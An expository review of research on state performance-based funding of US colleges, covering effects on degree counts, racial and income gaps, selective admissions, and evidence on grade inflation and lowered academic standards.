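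Two-year colleges responded differently. Sultana (2026), in *More STEM Credentials at What Cost?*, used data on more than 600 of them from 1997 to 2020 and found no overall change in STEM credentials, although there were signs of a shift toward shorter programs. The year-by-year estimates show a rise of about 2 percent in the third and fourth years, followed by a fall. Spending on instruction didn't increase either. Colleges must pay for the laboratories and specialist teachers that STEM programs need before they receive the premium. Sultana calls the results suggestive because few states had used the premium for long.

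In their national analysis, Ortagus and colleagues found that a premium for adult students raised the number of bachelor's degrees adults earned by 9.1 to 9.4 percent after five years, but did not detectably raise adults' share of all bachelor's degrees. Because federal figures on adult graduates start in 2012, the researchers counted only premiums introduced from 2014 onward. Their data end in 2019, so the five-year estimate must come from states that introduced the premium in 2014. They describe their findings on adults as exploratory. They found no effect on bachelor's degrees from premiums for Black, Hispanic and Native American students.

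Policies that last a long time may be another exception. The Century Foundation's *Why Performance-Based College Funding Doesn't Work* lists 12 studies, nearly all with null, mixed or negative results. In one, by Tandberg and Hillman, states with the policy produced about 0.05 standard deviations more bachelor's degrees than other states after about seven years. If the outcome follows a bell curve, that gain would move an average state from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Shin and colleagues also mention possible gains in states that kept the policy for more than seven years, but they say they "assumed" this.

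Favero and Rutherford, however, tested delays of various lengths and found no consistent delayed effect. The Century Foundation also cites a study that found Pennsylvania's regional universities produced no more degrees after nearly a decade of performance-based funding. Legislatures may also be more likely to keep a policy when graduation rates are already rising, so long-lasting policies could be linked to more degrees even if they had no effect.

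### Who gained and who lost

An unchanged total can hide gains for some students and losses for others. The national analysis by Ortagus and colleagues covered 1,091 two-year and 552 four-year institutions, and separated policies with more than 10 percent of state funds at stake from those with less. Policies below 10 percent had no detectable effect on bachelor's degrees among Black, Hispanic and Native American students. Larger stakes had different effects on different groups:

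| Credential and students | Estimated effect of larger stakes |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degrees, white students | 6.4 to 9.4% more after three to five years |
| Bachelor's degrees, Black, Hispanic and Native American students | 13.5 to 16.3% fewer after five or six years |
| Associate degrees, adult students | 9.5% more |
| Associate degrees, Black, Hispanic and Native American students | No detectable effect |

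Suppose that a university awards 600 bachelor's degrees a year to white students and 300 to Black, Hispanic and Native American students. At the midpoint of each range, it would award about 47 more degrees to white students and 45 fewer to Black, Hispanic and Native American students. The total would rise by only about two degrees, so a study of total degrees would find almost no effect.

The losses appear five or six years after the policy begins, about when an entering class with a different mix of students would be graduating. Part of the losses may therefore reflect whom universities admitted, as well as how effectively they supported their students.

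*Incentivizing Equity?* used synthetic control to study racial gaps in Ohio and Tennessee. The researchers explained in The Conversation that they compared white and Asian students with Black, Hispanic, Native American and Alaska Native students from 2004 to 2015. No gap narrowed in either state. The gap widened for certificates in Tennessee and for bachelor's degrees in Ohio, even though Ohio's formula paid extra for credentials earned by students from racial and ethnic minorities.

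The results for associate degrees are harder to interpret. Tennessee's policy increased the number that white and Asian students earned and had no detectable effect on the other group. Ohio's policy had no detectable effect on white and Asian students and reduced the number that the other group earned. The researchers found no measurable change in the gap between the groups in either state. These findings are consistent because an effect can be clear in one group and unclear in the other without the two effects being reliably different.

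*The Unequal Impacts of Performance-Based Funding on Institutional Resources in Higher Education* reports that high-stakes policies reduced state funding for historically Black universities and for four-year institutions with an above-average share of minority students. Such cuts leave less money for tutoring and advising, which could lower completion.

The evidence on historically Black institutions is inconsistent. Burmicky et al. (2024), in *Historically Black Colleges and Universities and Performance-Based Funding*, concluded from the literature that the early bonus models had harmed student performance, but Favero and Rutherford found that these institutions awarded about 1.2 more degrees per 100 students under bonus models. Under base models, the institutions' graduation rates fell relative to those of other universities.

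### Whether the studies missed an effect

Most national studies did not separate states with large stakes from states with small ones. If only a quarter of the states had stakes large enough to matter, and degrees rose by 4 percent in those states, the average effect would be 1 percent and easy to miss.

The disagreements over which states had the policy, and when, can also hide an effect. One dataset lists California as paying its community colleges for results from 1991 to 2001, but others omit it. Oklahoma's policy begins in the late 1990s in some datasets and in 2012 or 2013 in others. Putting such a state in the wrong group makes the two groups look more alike than they were. Favero and Rutherford tested this by removing Colorado, North Carolina and South Dakota, where sources disagreed most, and their results barely changed.

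The older difference-in-differences studies have another fault, which arises when states adopt a policy in different years. Suppose that the policy gives a state 10 more graduates in its first year, 20 in its second and so on. State A adopts it in 2010 and State B in 2014, with the first gains appearing a year later in each case. The standard calculation uses A as part of the comparison group for B, because A's policy status doesn't change in 2014. But A is still improving:

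| State | Extra graduates in 2014 | Extra graduates in 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adopted in 2010) | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| B (adopted in 2014) | 0 | 30 | +30 |

Subtracting A's change from B's gives an estimated effect of zero, even though the policy helped both states. The standard method averages comparisons like this one with sound comparisons to states that never adopted the policy. Its estimate will be too low if the benefits build gradually, and it would be especially likely to miss the effect of a policy that takes seven years to work.

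Newer methods compare states that have just adopted a policy only with states that haven't adopted it. Sultana found no overall rise in STEM credentials with either a newer method or the older one. Ortagus and colleagues checked their national analysis with four newer estimators, and the results mostly matched their original ones. So researchers who corrected the fault haven't found large gains. But Sultana studied only one premium at two-year colleges, and Ortagus and colleagues focused on particular groups of students. In 2025, Slaughter and Ortagus still listed the problem as a limitation of the research.

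Some studies may also exclude part of the effect by design. According to Slaughter and Ortagus, recent research suggests that adopting performance-based funding led states to give more money to community colleges but not to universities. A study that holds state funding constant, as the national analysis by Ortagus and colleagues does, leaves out any degrees that the extra money produced. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of the incentive alone, but a legislature may care about the total effect.

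### Why the reward moved its own measure so little

The number of bachelor's degrees awarded hardly changed under performance funding, whereas in the usual examples of Goodhart's law the measure rises while the goal does not. This limits how much universities can have gamed that measure. If the formula had led them to make their courses much easier to pass, they should have awarded noticeably more degrees, unless something else was holding the number down.

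In the small model of a college, tying funding to a measure barely changes the measure if the amount at stake is tiny, if effort does little to raise the measure, or if effort is very burdensome.

#### Small stakes

Most states put little money at stake. If this is why the policy did so little, larger stakes should produce more degrees.

Early evidence gave that idea some support. An analysis published by the London School of Economics (LSE 2014) linked bonus models to lower graduation rates, while its estimates for base models were positive but not statistically significant. Favero and Rutherford's estimate for degrees was also larger for base models than for bonus models, by about 0.16 per 100 students. But if the two estimates are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

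The direct tests are less encouraging. Ohio and Tennessee tied nearly all their state college funding to performance without a detectable rise in bachelor's degrees, and in the national analysis larger stakes helped some groups and hurt others. Small stakes probably explain why little happened in states that tied only 1 or 2 percent of funding to performance, but they can't easily explain the results in Ohio and Tennessee.

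A defender of the explanation could reply that even Ohio's stakes were smaller than they looked. According to the Century Foundation, public colleges were receiving more from tuition than from state appropriations by the mid-2010s. A formula that distributed all the state money would therefore have determined less than half of a typical college's combined income from those two sources.

#### An incentive that already existed

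Colleges funded by enrollment already had a financial reason to keep their students. Suppose a state pays $5,000 a year for each student and then switches to $20,000 for each graduate of a four-year program. If a student leaves after two years, the college loses $10,000 in future state payments under the old formula and $20,000 under the new one. It also loses two years of tuition under either formula.

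If this is right, the policy should have a larger effect in states that previously gave colleges roughly the same budget each year regardless of enrollment. The national studies generally don't sort states by their earlier formulas, so this prediction is largely untested. The policy should also work better on outcomes that enrollment funding never rewarded, such as which field students choose. The rise in STEM degrees at universities fits this second prediction, but the result at two-year colleges does not.

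#### Many overseers

*Four Decades of Performance Funding and Counting* (Li, 2021) describes Muhammad Azfar Nisar's argument that colleges play several "games" at once, and that state funding may not be the most important of them. If so, colleges that depend more on state money should respond more to performance funding. Shin and colleagues found somewhat better results at two-year colleges, which is consistent with this argument because community colleges tend to rely heavily on the state. But two-year colleges can also offer certificates, which take less time to produce than degrees, and this could also explain their better results.

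#### The difficulty of producing a graduate

The Century Foundation compares colleges with windshield installers, who produce more when paid for performance. An installer controls the whole job and can see at once whether it has worked. A student's graduation depends on many professors and advisers over several years, and on the student's preparation, family and money. A college that wants more graduates may not know how to produce them, or may not be able to afford what would help.

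If this is the main obstacle, putting more money at stake should achieve little on its own. Colleges with more resources should do better, and all colleges should respond mostly where they can make changes quickly. The results from Ohio and Tennessee, including the rise in certificates, fit these predictions. Favero and Rutherford also found some evidence that base models did more for graduation and retention at selective universities, which generally have more money and better-prepared students. But the pattern was uneven, and selective universities may have gained for other reasons.

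The Century Foundation adds that high stakes can weaken people's desire to do a job well for its own sake. A larger reward could then lead professors and advisers to put in less effort, although none of the college studies measures this directly.

Complete College America now proposes giving colleges money up front and requiring them to meet completion targets afterward. A college could then hire advisers before its number of graduates rose. If lack of money limits completion, completion should rise more under this arrangement than under formulas that pay only for past results.

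## Admitting students who are likelier to graduate

A college that doesn't know how to help more of its students graduate can still produce more graduates by changing which students it admits. In the example of 1,000 students, replacing 200 less-prepared entrants with well-prepared ones added 60 graduates without any improvement in teaching. Researchers call this selective admission, or cream-skimming. Several studies have found that public universities became more selective after their states began paying for results, though the changes were mostly small. The evidence that disadvantaged students lost places is weaker.

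### Why choosing students is easier than teaching them

A president and an admissions director can raise the minimum test score for next fall's class without asking professors to change anything. Raising the graduation rate of students already enrolled requires many professors and advisers to cooperate. For this reason, Denisa Gándara and Amanda Rutherford, who published a national study of performance funding and admissions in 2020, expected the policy to affect admissions more than graduation. Admissions is also simpler, since high school grades and test scores already help predict who will finish.

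A new entering class also changes a university's figures quickly. Many states pay universities when students complete courses, which starts in the first term, and when students return for a second year. Lahr and colleagues point out that better teaching and advising usually take longer to show results. An administrator at an Ohio university told them that its enrollment office was deliberately bringing in students with higher test scores. The university expected course completions to rise first, then retention, then graduation.

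A university that admits students more selectively loses the tuition of those it turns away unless others take their places. *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity* (Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues, 2021) reports average in-state tuition of about $8,100 at universities in states with large stakes. At that price, leaving 200 places empty would cost about $1.6 million in the first year.

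Filling the places with better-prepared students may require scholarships. In the example, each replacement brought the college an average of $3,000 in performance money, less than the $4,000 cost of a scholarship of $1,000 a year for four years. The scholarship might still pay for itself, since well-prepared students are more likely to stay and keep paying tuition. Selective admission is cheapest for a university that already has more well-prepared applicants than places.

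### Indiana's universities

The clearest evidence from a single state comes from Indiana. In *An Examination of the (Un)Intended Consequences of Performance Funding in Higher Education*, Umbricht, Fernandez and Ortagus (2017) used difference-in-differences to compare Indiana's public universities with universities elsewhere. They found no increase in the number of graduates, but the state's universities became more selective.

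In a 2016 article in The Conversation, Robert Kelchen and L. J. Stedrak, who also study college finance, reported that admission rates fell by nearly 10 percent relative to similar colleges in other states, and that scores on the ACT, an entrance test with a maximum of 36, rose by nearly a full point. If the fall was 10 percent of the earlier rate, a university that used to admit 70 percent of its applicants would now admit about 63 percent. Umbricht and colleagues measured ACT scores at the 25th percentile, the score that a quarter of entering students fall below. One would expect that score to rise if universities were turning away their weakest applicants.

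Fewer minority students entered Indiana's universities than entered the comparison universities, but Umbricht and colleagues found only limited evidence that the policy harmed minority and low-income applicants. In a 2018 study of Indiana, Birdsall also concluded that performance funding had restricted access. The two studies support each other less than studies of different states would, because other changes in Indiana during those years could have affected both results.

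Performance determined only about 6 percent of Indiana's base funding in 2014. If the policy did make the universities more selective, a fairly weak incentive was enough to change admissions without changing the number of graduates. The small share of funding at stake also makes it more plausible that the universities became more selective for other reasons.

### What college staff described

Between August 2012 and April 2014, Lahr, Dougherty and colleagues interviewed 222 people by telephone from nine universities and nine community colleges in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee. Within each state, they chose colleges that differed in revenue per student, skill at analyzing data, and numbers of low-income and minority students. They interviewed department chairs and deans as well as presidents because they didn't think senior administrators' accounts were enough.

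Interviewees mentioned restricted admission more often than any other unintended effect, ahead of weaker academic standards. Sixty-eight people at 14 of the 18 colleges brought it up. Only 27 of them described restrictions that had already happened or that their college had taken concrete steps toward, while the other 41 described restrictions that might happen.

| Way of restricting admission | People who mentioned it | Already happening | Possible |
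|---|---|---|---|
| Raising entry requirements | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| General restrictions, no method given | 22 | 1 | 21 |
| Selective recruitment | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Targeted financial aid | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The first column adds up to more than 68 because some people mentioned several methods.

All 30 people who mentioned higher entry requirements worked at universities. Some universities asked for better grades or test scores. Others cut back on conditional admission, which lets students who miss the usual requirements enroll if, for example, they attend regular advising sessions and keep up their grades. Selective recruitment meant seeking more out-of-state and international students, or recruiting less at high schools with many poorly prepared students. Targeted aid meant moving scholarship money from students who needed it to students with strong records. A faculty leader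 in Ohio explained the appeal: "I can graduate a valedictorian in three years no problem."

Counting people overstates how widespread these changes were. Thirteen of the 27 who described actual restrictions worked at the same Indiana university, and another 11 worked at three universities in Ohio. Staff reported actual restrictions at six of the nine universities. Only three of the 68 people worked in Tennessee, although that state had far more money at stake than Indiana. Lahr and colleagues suggest that this is because Tennessee had had more time to fix problems with its policy and its colleges had had more time to get used to it.

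Staff could also be wrong about the consequences. One interviewee in Indiana said that ending conditional admission had dramatically reduced the number of African American students. Lahr and colleagues checked federal data and found that the African American share of that university's enrollment rose by half a percentage point between 2010 and 2012. This doesn't quite refute the interviewee, since the number of Black students can fall while their share rises if total enrollment shrinks. The data also stopped in 2012, before the last interviews. Across the nine universities, the share fell at six and rose at three, and no change exceeded 1.3 points.

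### National estimates

Gándara and Rutherford looked for the same pattern nationally in data on 587 public four-year institutions from 2001 to 2014. They compared universities under performance funding with those in other states, and analyzed bonus and base funding models separately. Test scores are on the SAT's 1,600-point scale, and first-generation students are those whose parents did not attend college or did not finish it.

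| Outcome | Any policy, at the start | Bonus models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants admitted | −2.2 points | (+0.1 points) | −3.3 points |
| 25th-percentile test score | +9.3 | (+3.1) | +11.6 |
| 75th-percentile test score | (+2.6) | (−2.6) | +7.0 |
| Number of Black students | −2.6% | −2.7% | (−1.6%) |
| Number of Hispanic students | (−2.0%) | (−1.0%) | (−0.2%) |
| Share who ever received a Pell Grant | (+0.1 points) | (+0.1 points) | +0.6 points |
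| Share who are first-generation students | −0.3 points | −0.4 points | −0.3 points |

Estimates in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The first column shows the change when a policy began, and the other two show averages over the years it was in force.

These effects are small. A rise of 9.3 points is about a tenth of the standard deviation among universities under performance funding, and would take the 25th-percentile score at the average one from 963.5 to 972.8. At a university with 10,000 students, the fall in the first-generation share would mean about 34 fewer first-generation students. The effects on admission rates and test scores also faded. At the estimated pace, the fall in the admission rate would disappear after about six years.

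A university's admission rate can fall because more students apply, even if it admits as many as before. Gándara and Rutherford found that universities under performance funding attracted more applicants without admitting detectably more students. A university that admits 720 of 1,000 applicants has a rate of 72 percent. If 1,032 people apply the next year and it again admits 720, the rate drops to 69.8 percent, which matches the estimated effect. With more applicants to choose from, the university can fill the same number of places with students who have better records.

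Base models were more strongly linked than bonus models to admission rates and test scores, but the pattern for disadvantaged students is less consistent. The share of first-generation students fell under both models, and somewhat more under bonus models. The share of students who had ever received a Pell Grant rose under base models, but it should have fallen if universities were screening out disadvantaged students in general.

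Gándara and Rutherford offer two explanations. The first is that the share of students with Pell Grants grew after the Great Recession, just as base models were spreading. This could account for the result only if the share grew more in the states that adopted base models. The second is that the rise came from states that paid premiums for disadvantaged students, and they found signs of this. Formulas often rewarded colleges for low-income students but rarely for first-generation students, so universities may have kept admitting low-income students while admitting fewer first-generation students.

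Gándara and Rutherford caution that their estimates don't establish cause and effect. Black and Hispanic enrollment was already falling before the policies began, and they doubt that admission rates met the parallel-trends assumption. The fall in first-generation students appears to follow the start of the policies. But when they divided the universities by selectivity, the first-generation share initially rose at the more selective ones, and most of the other enrollment effects disappeared. The test-score results were more consistent, with 25th-percentile scores rising in both groups, though the increase is less certain at the more selective universities.

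Rosinger and colleagues repeated the test with 581 universities, data from 1997 to 2019 and better records of how much money was at stake. Their standard errors also allow for similarities among universities in the same state, which Gándara and Rutherford's don't. They estimated that having any performance funding raised 25th-percentile scores by about 4 points, an effect they couldn't distinguish from zero. With more than 10 percent of state funds at stake, the estimate was about 14 points, but it missed their strict 1 percent threshold for significance. At moderately selective universities, that estimate was 18 points and met the threshold. The two studies' estimates aren't exactly comparable because Rosinger and colleagues converted scores to a newer version of the SAT scale.

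They found no clear change in admission rates at any level of stakes, which is a reason to doubt the fall that Gándara and Rutherford reported. The finding doesn't contradict the rise in test scores, since a university can admit the same proportion of applicants and still choose different ones.

The journal version of this study measured the share of a university's revenue at stake. Higher Ed Dive reported that each additional percentage point raised the 25th-percentile SAT score by 0.9 points, with no significant effect at the 75th percentile. With 10 percent of revenue at stake, the 25th-percentile score would therefore rise by about 9 points. Indiana had also seen scores rise at the bottom of the entering class.

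### Whether disadvantaged students lost places

Higher test scores don't show which students a university stopped admitting, but college accounts offer some evidence. Kelchen and Stedrak found that revenue from Pell Grants fell by about 2 percent at both two-year and four-year colleges under performance funding, which suggests that the colleges enrolled fewer low-income students. Four-year colleges also gave more grants from their own funds. Kelchen and Stedrak thought these might be merit scholarships meant to attract wealthier students, but their data didn't separate merit aid from need-based aid. Pell revenue is also an indirect measure of low-income enrollment, because it depends on the size of the grants as well as the number of recipients.

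Kelchen's later work found less cause for concern. Critics often accused earlier formulas of encouraging selectivity, and many newer ones reward colleges for enrolling underrepresented students (Kelchen, 2018, *New Research on Equity Provisions in State Performance Funding Policies*). In a national study published that year, Kelchen examined the enrollment of minority and low-income students directly and concluded that performance funding did not strongly harm them.

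Rosinger and colleagues largely agree. Across all four-year universities, neither small nor large stakes detectably changed the enrollment of minority students, federal grant recipients, adults or first-generation students. But with small stakes, minority enrollment fell by roughly 9 percent at both the most selective universities and minority-serving institutions, which include historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Larger stakes had no significant effect at either.

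It would be odd for a small incentive to do more harm than a large one. The researchers suggest that states with small stakes were less likely to pay premiums for disadvantaged students. Chance is another possible explanation, because they made 84 such estimates, covering seven outcomes, six sets of universities and two levels of stakes. At a 1 percent threshold, about one would be significant even if the policy had no effect. Eight were, including four increases in test scores, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. Still, any single subgroup result deserves caution.

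The peer-reviewed version, *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity* (2023), reports "suggestive evidence" that minority enrollment falls as more revenue depends on performance. It also warns of possible bias, unconvincing pre-policy trends and wide confidence intervals. Higher Ed Dive reported that the fall was confined to moderately selective universities, the group in which the working paper had found the clearest rise in test scores.

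A newer study by researchers at the University of Illinois used federal data from 2010 to 2020. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds Performance-Based State Funding Policies Lead to Declines in Black Undergraduate* reports that the study linked performance funding to falling Black undergraduate enrollment at highly visible public universities. These universities probably have more applicants than places, so they can replace the students they turn away. Losses concentrated there would be easy to miss in a national average.

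### Prestige and what legislators wanted

Universities had reasons to become more selective before any state paid them for graduates. Admitting students with higher test scores improves a university's standing in some rankings and helps it attract students and donors. In a 2015 case study of Tennessee, Ness, Deupree and Gándara found that officials at the state's leading university gave little attention to performance funding because they were trying to build a top-ranked research institution.

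Universities' own ambition could explain some of the estimates if those in states that adopted performance funding were already raising their admissions standards faster than others. Test scores were higher where more funding depended on performance, which suggests that the money also had an effect. But tying large amounts to performance became common only after 2009, when the recession was also changing who applied to college.

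The interviews suggest that the two motives worked together. At well-resourced universities that weren't major research institutions, staff generally welcomed greater selectivity. Staff at the universities with the fewest resources in Ohio and Indiana had reservations, because their institutions had traditionally served most local students who applied. A professor at an Indiana university that had once admitted everyone said it had recently been designated selective for the first time, and that performance funding had "played a role". If the university wanted to become more selective anyway, the formula gave it a financial reason to do so sooner.

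Gándara and Rutherford also raise the possibility that some legislators expected universities to become more selective, or at least didn't mind. In states where that was true, selective admission wouldn't be gaming. One Indiana professor defended the stricter requirements by arguing that many of the students his university used to admit should have started with remedial work at Ivy Tech, the state's community college.

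The effect of that arrangement on the state's number of graduates depends on what happens to the students whom universities turn away. Suppose a university rejects 100 applicants, 40 of whom would have earned a bachelor's degree there. If 40 of the 100 start at Ivy Tech, transfer and finish, the state gets the same number of graduates, though perhaps later. If only 20 do, the state has 20 fewer graduates, even though the university's graduation rate has gone up. None of the studies of university admissions followed rejected applicants.

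### Colleges that admit everyone

Community colleges usually can't respond this way because they have no minimum grades or test scores to raise. Of the 24 people at community colleges who mentioned restricted admission to Lahr and colleagues, 23 said it could happen, and one, in the central office of Indiana's community college system, said it had. The difference between community colleges and universities may partly reflect timing, since the researchers interviewed community college staff 12 to 18 months before university staff. They also wondered whether people at open-admission colleges were more reluctant to acknowledge restricting access.

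An open-admission college can still influence who enrolls. One administrator said some applicants need a lot of help just to get into a class, with staff reminding them of every deadline, form and placement test. If the college stopped doing this, some of those students would never enroll, even though it hadn't rejected anyone. Another college, in Ohio, had guaranteed graduates of local high schools that a Pell Grant or the college's own scholarship would meet their tuition needs. A committee there was drawing up changes to favor students who seemed more likely to finish.

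These methods are hard for a state to detect. A college that admits everyone has an admission rate of 100 percent before and after using them, and it usually has no entrance-test scores to report. The two measures that revealed greater selectivity in Indiana would therefore not reveal these methods. Kelchen and Stedrak found that Pell revenue fell at two-year colleges, which is consistent with this kind of discouragement, but low-income students may also have stayed away or enrolled for fewer courses for reasons unrelated to the formula.

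## Making it easier to pass

A community college that can't choose its students still decides what they must do to pass. Its professors write the exams, mark them and set the pass mark. The college decides which courses a degree requires, certifies that a student has completed them, and then collects money from the state for the degree. Universities have the same control. Outside fields such as nursing, where graduates must pass a licensing exam, the state usually has no evidence beyond the college's own certification that a student has learned enough to graduate.

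Colleges also control how they classify their results. *The Impacts of State Performance Funding Systems on Higher Education Institutions* (Dougherty and Reddy, 2011) reviewed 40 studies, mostly of early bonus programs. One study described Ohio branch campuses that met a transfer target by relabeling students as transfers when they entered their third year in the same university system. In another, a faculty leader in Tennessee said that departments could ask friends to carry out their external reviews.

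A college can make it easier to graduate in several ways, not all of which are gaming. It can inflate grades by giving higher marks for the same work, such as passing an essay that would have failed five years earlier. It can require less, for example by dropping statistics from a degree. Administrators can press professors to fail fewer students, and the professors may respond by grading more gently or by spending more time with struggling students. The college can also remove an obstacle that served no purpose, such as a form that students must file to receive a degree they have already earned. Abolishing the form increases the number of graduates without reducing what they know, which is what the state wants.

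Useful and harmful changes can be hard to separate. Several Florida community colleges removed obstacles to earning a degree. Dougherty and Reddy report that many of these were needless, but removing obstacles could also mean removing difficult coursework that mattered.

Performance money usually goes into a college's general budget, which a department chair at Tennessee Technological University called a "black hole" to most faculty. Any pressure to pass more students therefore has to reach professors through administrators. The head of a professors' association at a Florida community college said that faculty had to report every meeting with a struggling student and explain why any student had left. A professor at an Ohio university told Lahr and colleagues that the university openly discussed which courses had high failure rates and held up those with low rates as successes, though nobody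 gave direct orders.

### What college staff reported

In the interviews that Lahr and colleagues conducted in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee, 59 people at 16 of the 18 colleges talked about weaker academic standards. Only 18 of the 59 described actual changes, and the rest described possible ones.

| Way of weakening standards | People who mentioned it | Already happening | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
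| Lower demands in class, including grade inflation | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| Fewer degree requirements | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Less time in remedial courses | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Forgiving bad grades | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Steering students into easier courses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Many people feared grade inflation, but only three said it was happening. Some of the fear rested on rumor. A senior administrator at an Ohio community college had heard that other colleges planned to abolish failing grades, but admitted not knowing of any that did. A Tennessee dean worried about diluted courses, but said the college's own leaders had refused to push for them.

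Most of the actual cases involved degree requirements, and nine of the 14 people who mentioned requirements worked in Indiana. The state's community college system had started awarding an associate degree to students once they reached 60 credits, no matter how often they had changed majors. It also removed courses from programs that required more than 60. Officials in its central office said they did this in direct response to performance funding.

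It isn't clear that this was gaming. A student who had drifted between three majors and might have left with nothing now had a degree, though perhaps a less informative guide to what the student had studied. Lahr and colleagues count the change as a weakening of standards but accept that such changes often remove needless barriers. The interviews are good evidence that colleges changed their requirements because of the money, but much weaker evidence that students learned less as a result.

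The subject came up most often in Ohio, where 28 of the 79 people interviewed at colleges raised it, compared with 15 of 72 in Tennessee and 12 of 71 in Indiana. (These figures leave out four reports from Indiana's central office.) Ohio was revising its formula at the time, and the share of community college funding that depended on results was due to rise from 10 percent in the 2013 fiscal year to 100 percent in 2015, so staff had a particular reason to think about what could go wrong. The interviews ended before the change was complete, so they can't show whether those fears came true.

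In Tennessee, only three people mentioned restricted admission, so lower standards were the larger worry there. One professor explained that faculty who want better results would normally ask for better-prepared students, but the state wanted more graduates. Faculty therefore assumed the state was asking them to "water down" what they were doing.

Community college staff raised the subject slightly more often than university staff (32 to 27), whereas university staff were nearly twice as likely to mention admissions. This difference would make sense if colleges that can't select their students feel more pressure on their grading. Universities supplied more of the actual cases (11 to seven), possibly because the researchers interviewed their staff later. Nearly half of the university reports came from the three universities that the researchers had judged least able to respond to the formula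 in other ways. Community colleges showed no such pattern.

Deans and faculty made up 34 of the 59 people who mentioned standards but only 29 of the 68 who mentioned admissions. They know more about grading than a finance director does, but a professor who has quietly lowered a pass mark has good reason not to tell a researcher. The team also didn't interview adjuncts, the part-time instructors who teach a large share of courses. Adjuncts may be the least able to resist pressure to pass more students, because they have little job security and colleges often decide whether to rehire them based on student evaluations, which tend to be better when grades are higher.

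Several professors said they would fight any lowering of standards, but their resistance would matter only if they had a say. At one community college, a committee spent weeks redesigning remedial courses before learning that a vice president had already settled the matter. A dean there believed the vice president wanted to raise success rates quickly.

The evidence from older research is no stronger. Five of the 40 studies that Dougherty and Reddy reviewed discussed grade inflation or weaker standards: three in Tennessee and one each in Florida and Washington State. The Washington study recorded fears about what a new program might do. Dougherty and Reddy criticize the interview research as a whole for often covering a single state or college, and for relying on what people say without checking it against other evidence. A Washington Monthly commentary on their review stated without qualification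 that paying for performance leads to grade inflation, but five studies of this kind can't support that claim.

### A direct test in Germany

No American study appears to have isolated the effect of performance-based funding on grades or learning. The closest test comes from Germany, where the state of North Rhine-Westphalia began allocating a small part of its university funding based on results in 1993, at first using only the number of graduates. In *Performance-related Funding of Universities*, Bauer and Grave (2011) used difference-in-differences to compare students at two of the state's universities with students at five institutions in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg. Their main sample contained 9,496 students surveyed between the mid-1980s and 1997.

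They found no grade inflation. After adjusting for students' high school grades, family background, field of study and other factors, they estimated that the policy lowered average grades by 0.03 points on a six-point scale. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.12 to a rise of about 0.05. They also found no increase in the lowest grades, which should have risen if professors had merely relaxed the standard for passing.

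But the incentive was small. Results determined 0.5 percent of state funding in 1994 and 3 percent in 1997, when the number of graduates accounted for 35 percent of the performance money. That means about 1 percent of a university's state funding depended on how many students graduated. Bauer and Grave acknowledge that this may have been too little to tempt anyone, and that they could measure only short-term effects. Their survey also covered only students who were still enrolled. If easier marking kept weak students from dropping out, those students' low grades would have pulled down the average and hidden some of the grade inflation.

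Incentives may have more effect when they go to the person who does the grading. Bauer and Grave cite a study of individual incentives for schoolteachers in Portugal that found lower achievement and more grade inflation, but studies of performance pay for teachers in England, India and Israel found that students did better. The German scheme paid universities, so its results are little evidence of how paying the people who give the grades would work.

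### Rising grades and rising graduation rates

American college grades have risen, and the rise seems to have produced more graduates. *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2022) compares students from the high school classes of 1992 and 2004. Among those who went to college, the share with a bachelor's degree eight years after high school rose from 48.7 to 52.5 percent. The later students entered with slightly lower math scores, and their colleges had slightly more students per professor. Yet their average first-year grade was 2.65 on a four-point scale, up from 2.44.

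The researchers estimated how strongly grades and other characteristics predicted graduation in the later group. They then calculated how many of those students would have graduated with the earlier group's grades. The graduation rate would have been 3.57 percentage points lower, which is 95 percent of the total rise of 3.77 points. The remaining 0.2 points combine a drop of about 1.1 points from measured changes in students and colleges with a rise of about 1.3 points from factors the researchers couldn't identify. This is a statistical breakdown, and treating the 95 percent as the share of the rise that grades caused requires strong assumptions.

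Denning and colleagues tested whether higher grades reflected more learning, using records from a public liberal arts college where two required science courses often reused the same final exam. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by 0.05 to 0.06 points for each later year of entry, or more than half a point over a decade. The final counted for only 20 to 26 percent of the course grade, so students might have improved on their other work. But easier grading is the likelier explanation, because students nationally were spending less time studying over roughly the same period.

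Denning and colleagues name performance-based funding as one possible cause of easier grading but don't test it. It can explain little of the rise up to 2004. The later group entered college around that year, and only seven states were paying for results in 2005, most with small bonuses. Grades also rose at private nonprofit colleges, which the state formulas described here don't cover. Professors and departments had other reasons to grade generously, since high grades bring better student evaluations and attract more students to a department's courses. It is unknown whether performance funding added to grade inflation after 2010, when many more states adopted it.

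### Why easier passing is hard to detect

Lower course standards are harder to study than selective admission. Researchers can study admission with figures that universities already publish, as Gándara and Rutherford did in *Completion at the Expense of Access?* (2020). Entrance-test scores are especially useful because the universities don't set or mark the tests. Course grades have no common scale, so a B in chemistry can mean different things at two colleges, or at the same college ten years apart. Changes in admissions policy are also usually written down, whereas professors can lower standards through hundreds of small decisions that they make alone and never record.

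Average grades can also miss the kind of inflation that a completion formula rewards. In a class of 100 students, turning five Fs into Ds might raise the number who pass from 80 to 85, but it raises the average grade by only 0.05 points. Turning 20 Bs into As raises the average by 0.2 points without changing the number who pass. A newer study of high schools that Denning co-authored treats inflation of average grades and of passing grades as separate problems, according to the Badger Institute's *New study*. A researcher studying the effects of performance funding would want to measure inflation of passing grades, along with how many students withdrew before they could fail.

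Lahr and colleagues suggest that states track grades and degree requirements over time and survey professors anonymously about pressure to lower standards. Grade records would show a sudden rise in passes but not whether better teaching caused it. Results in later courses could help explain the rise. If more students pass algebra but a smaller share of them then pass calculus, algebra has probably become easier, as long as calculus hasn't changed too. The most convincing study would give students the same exam before and after the policy began, in states with and without it, and compare their scores with their grades. That would require colleges in several states to have already been using a common exam before the policy began.

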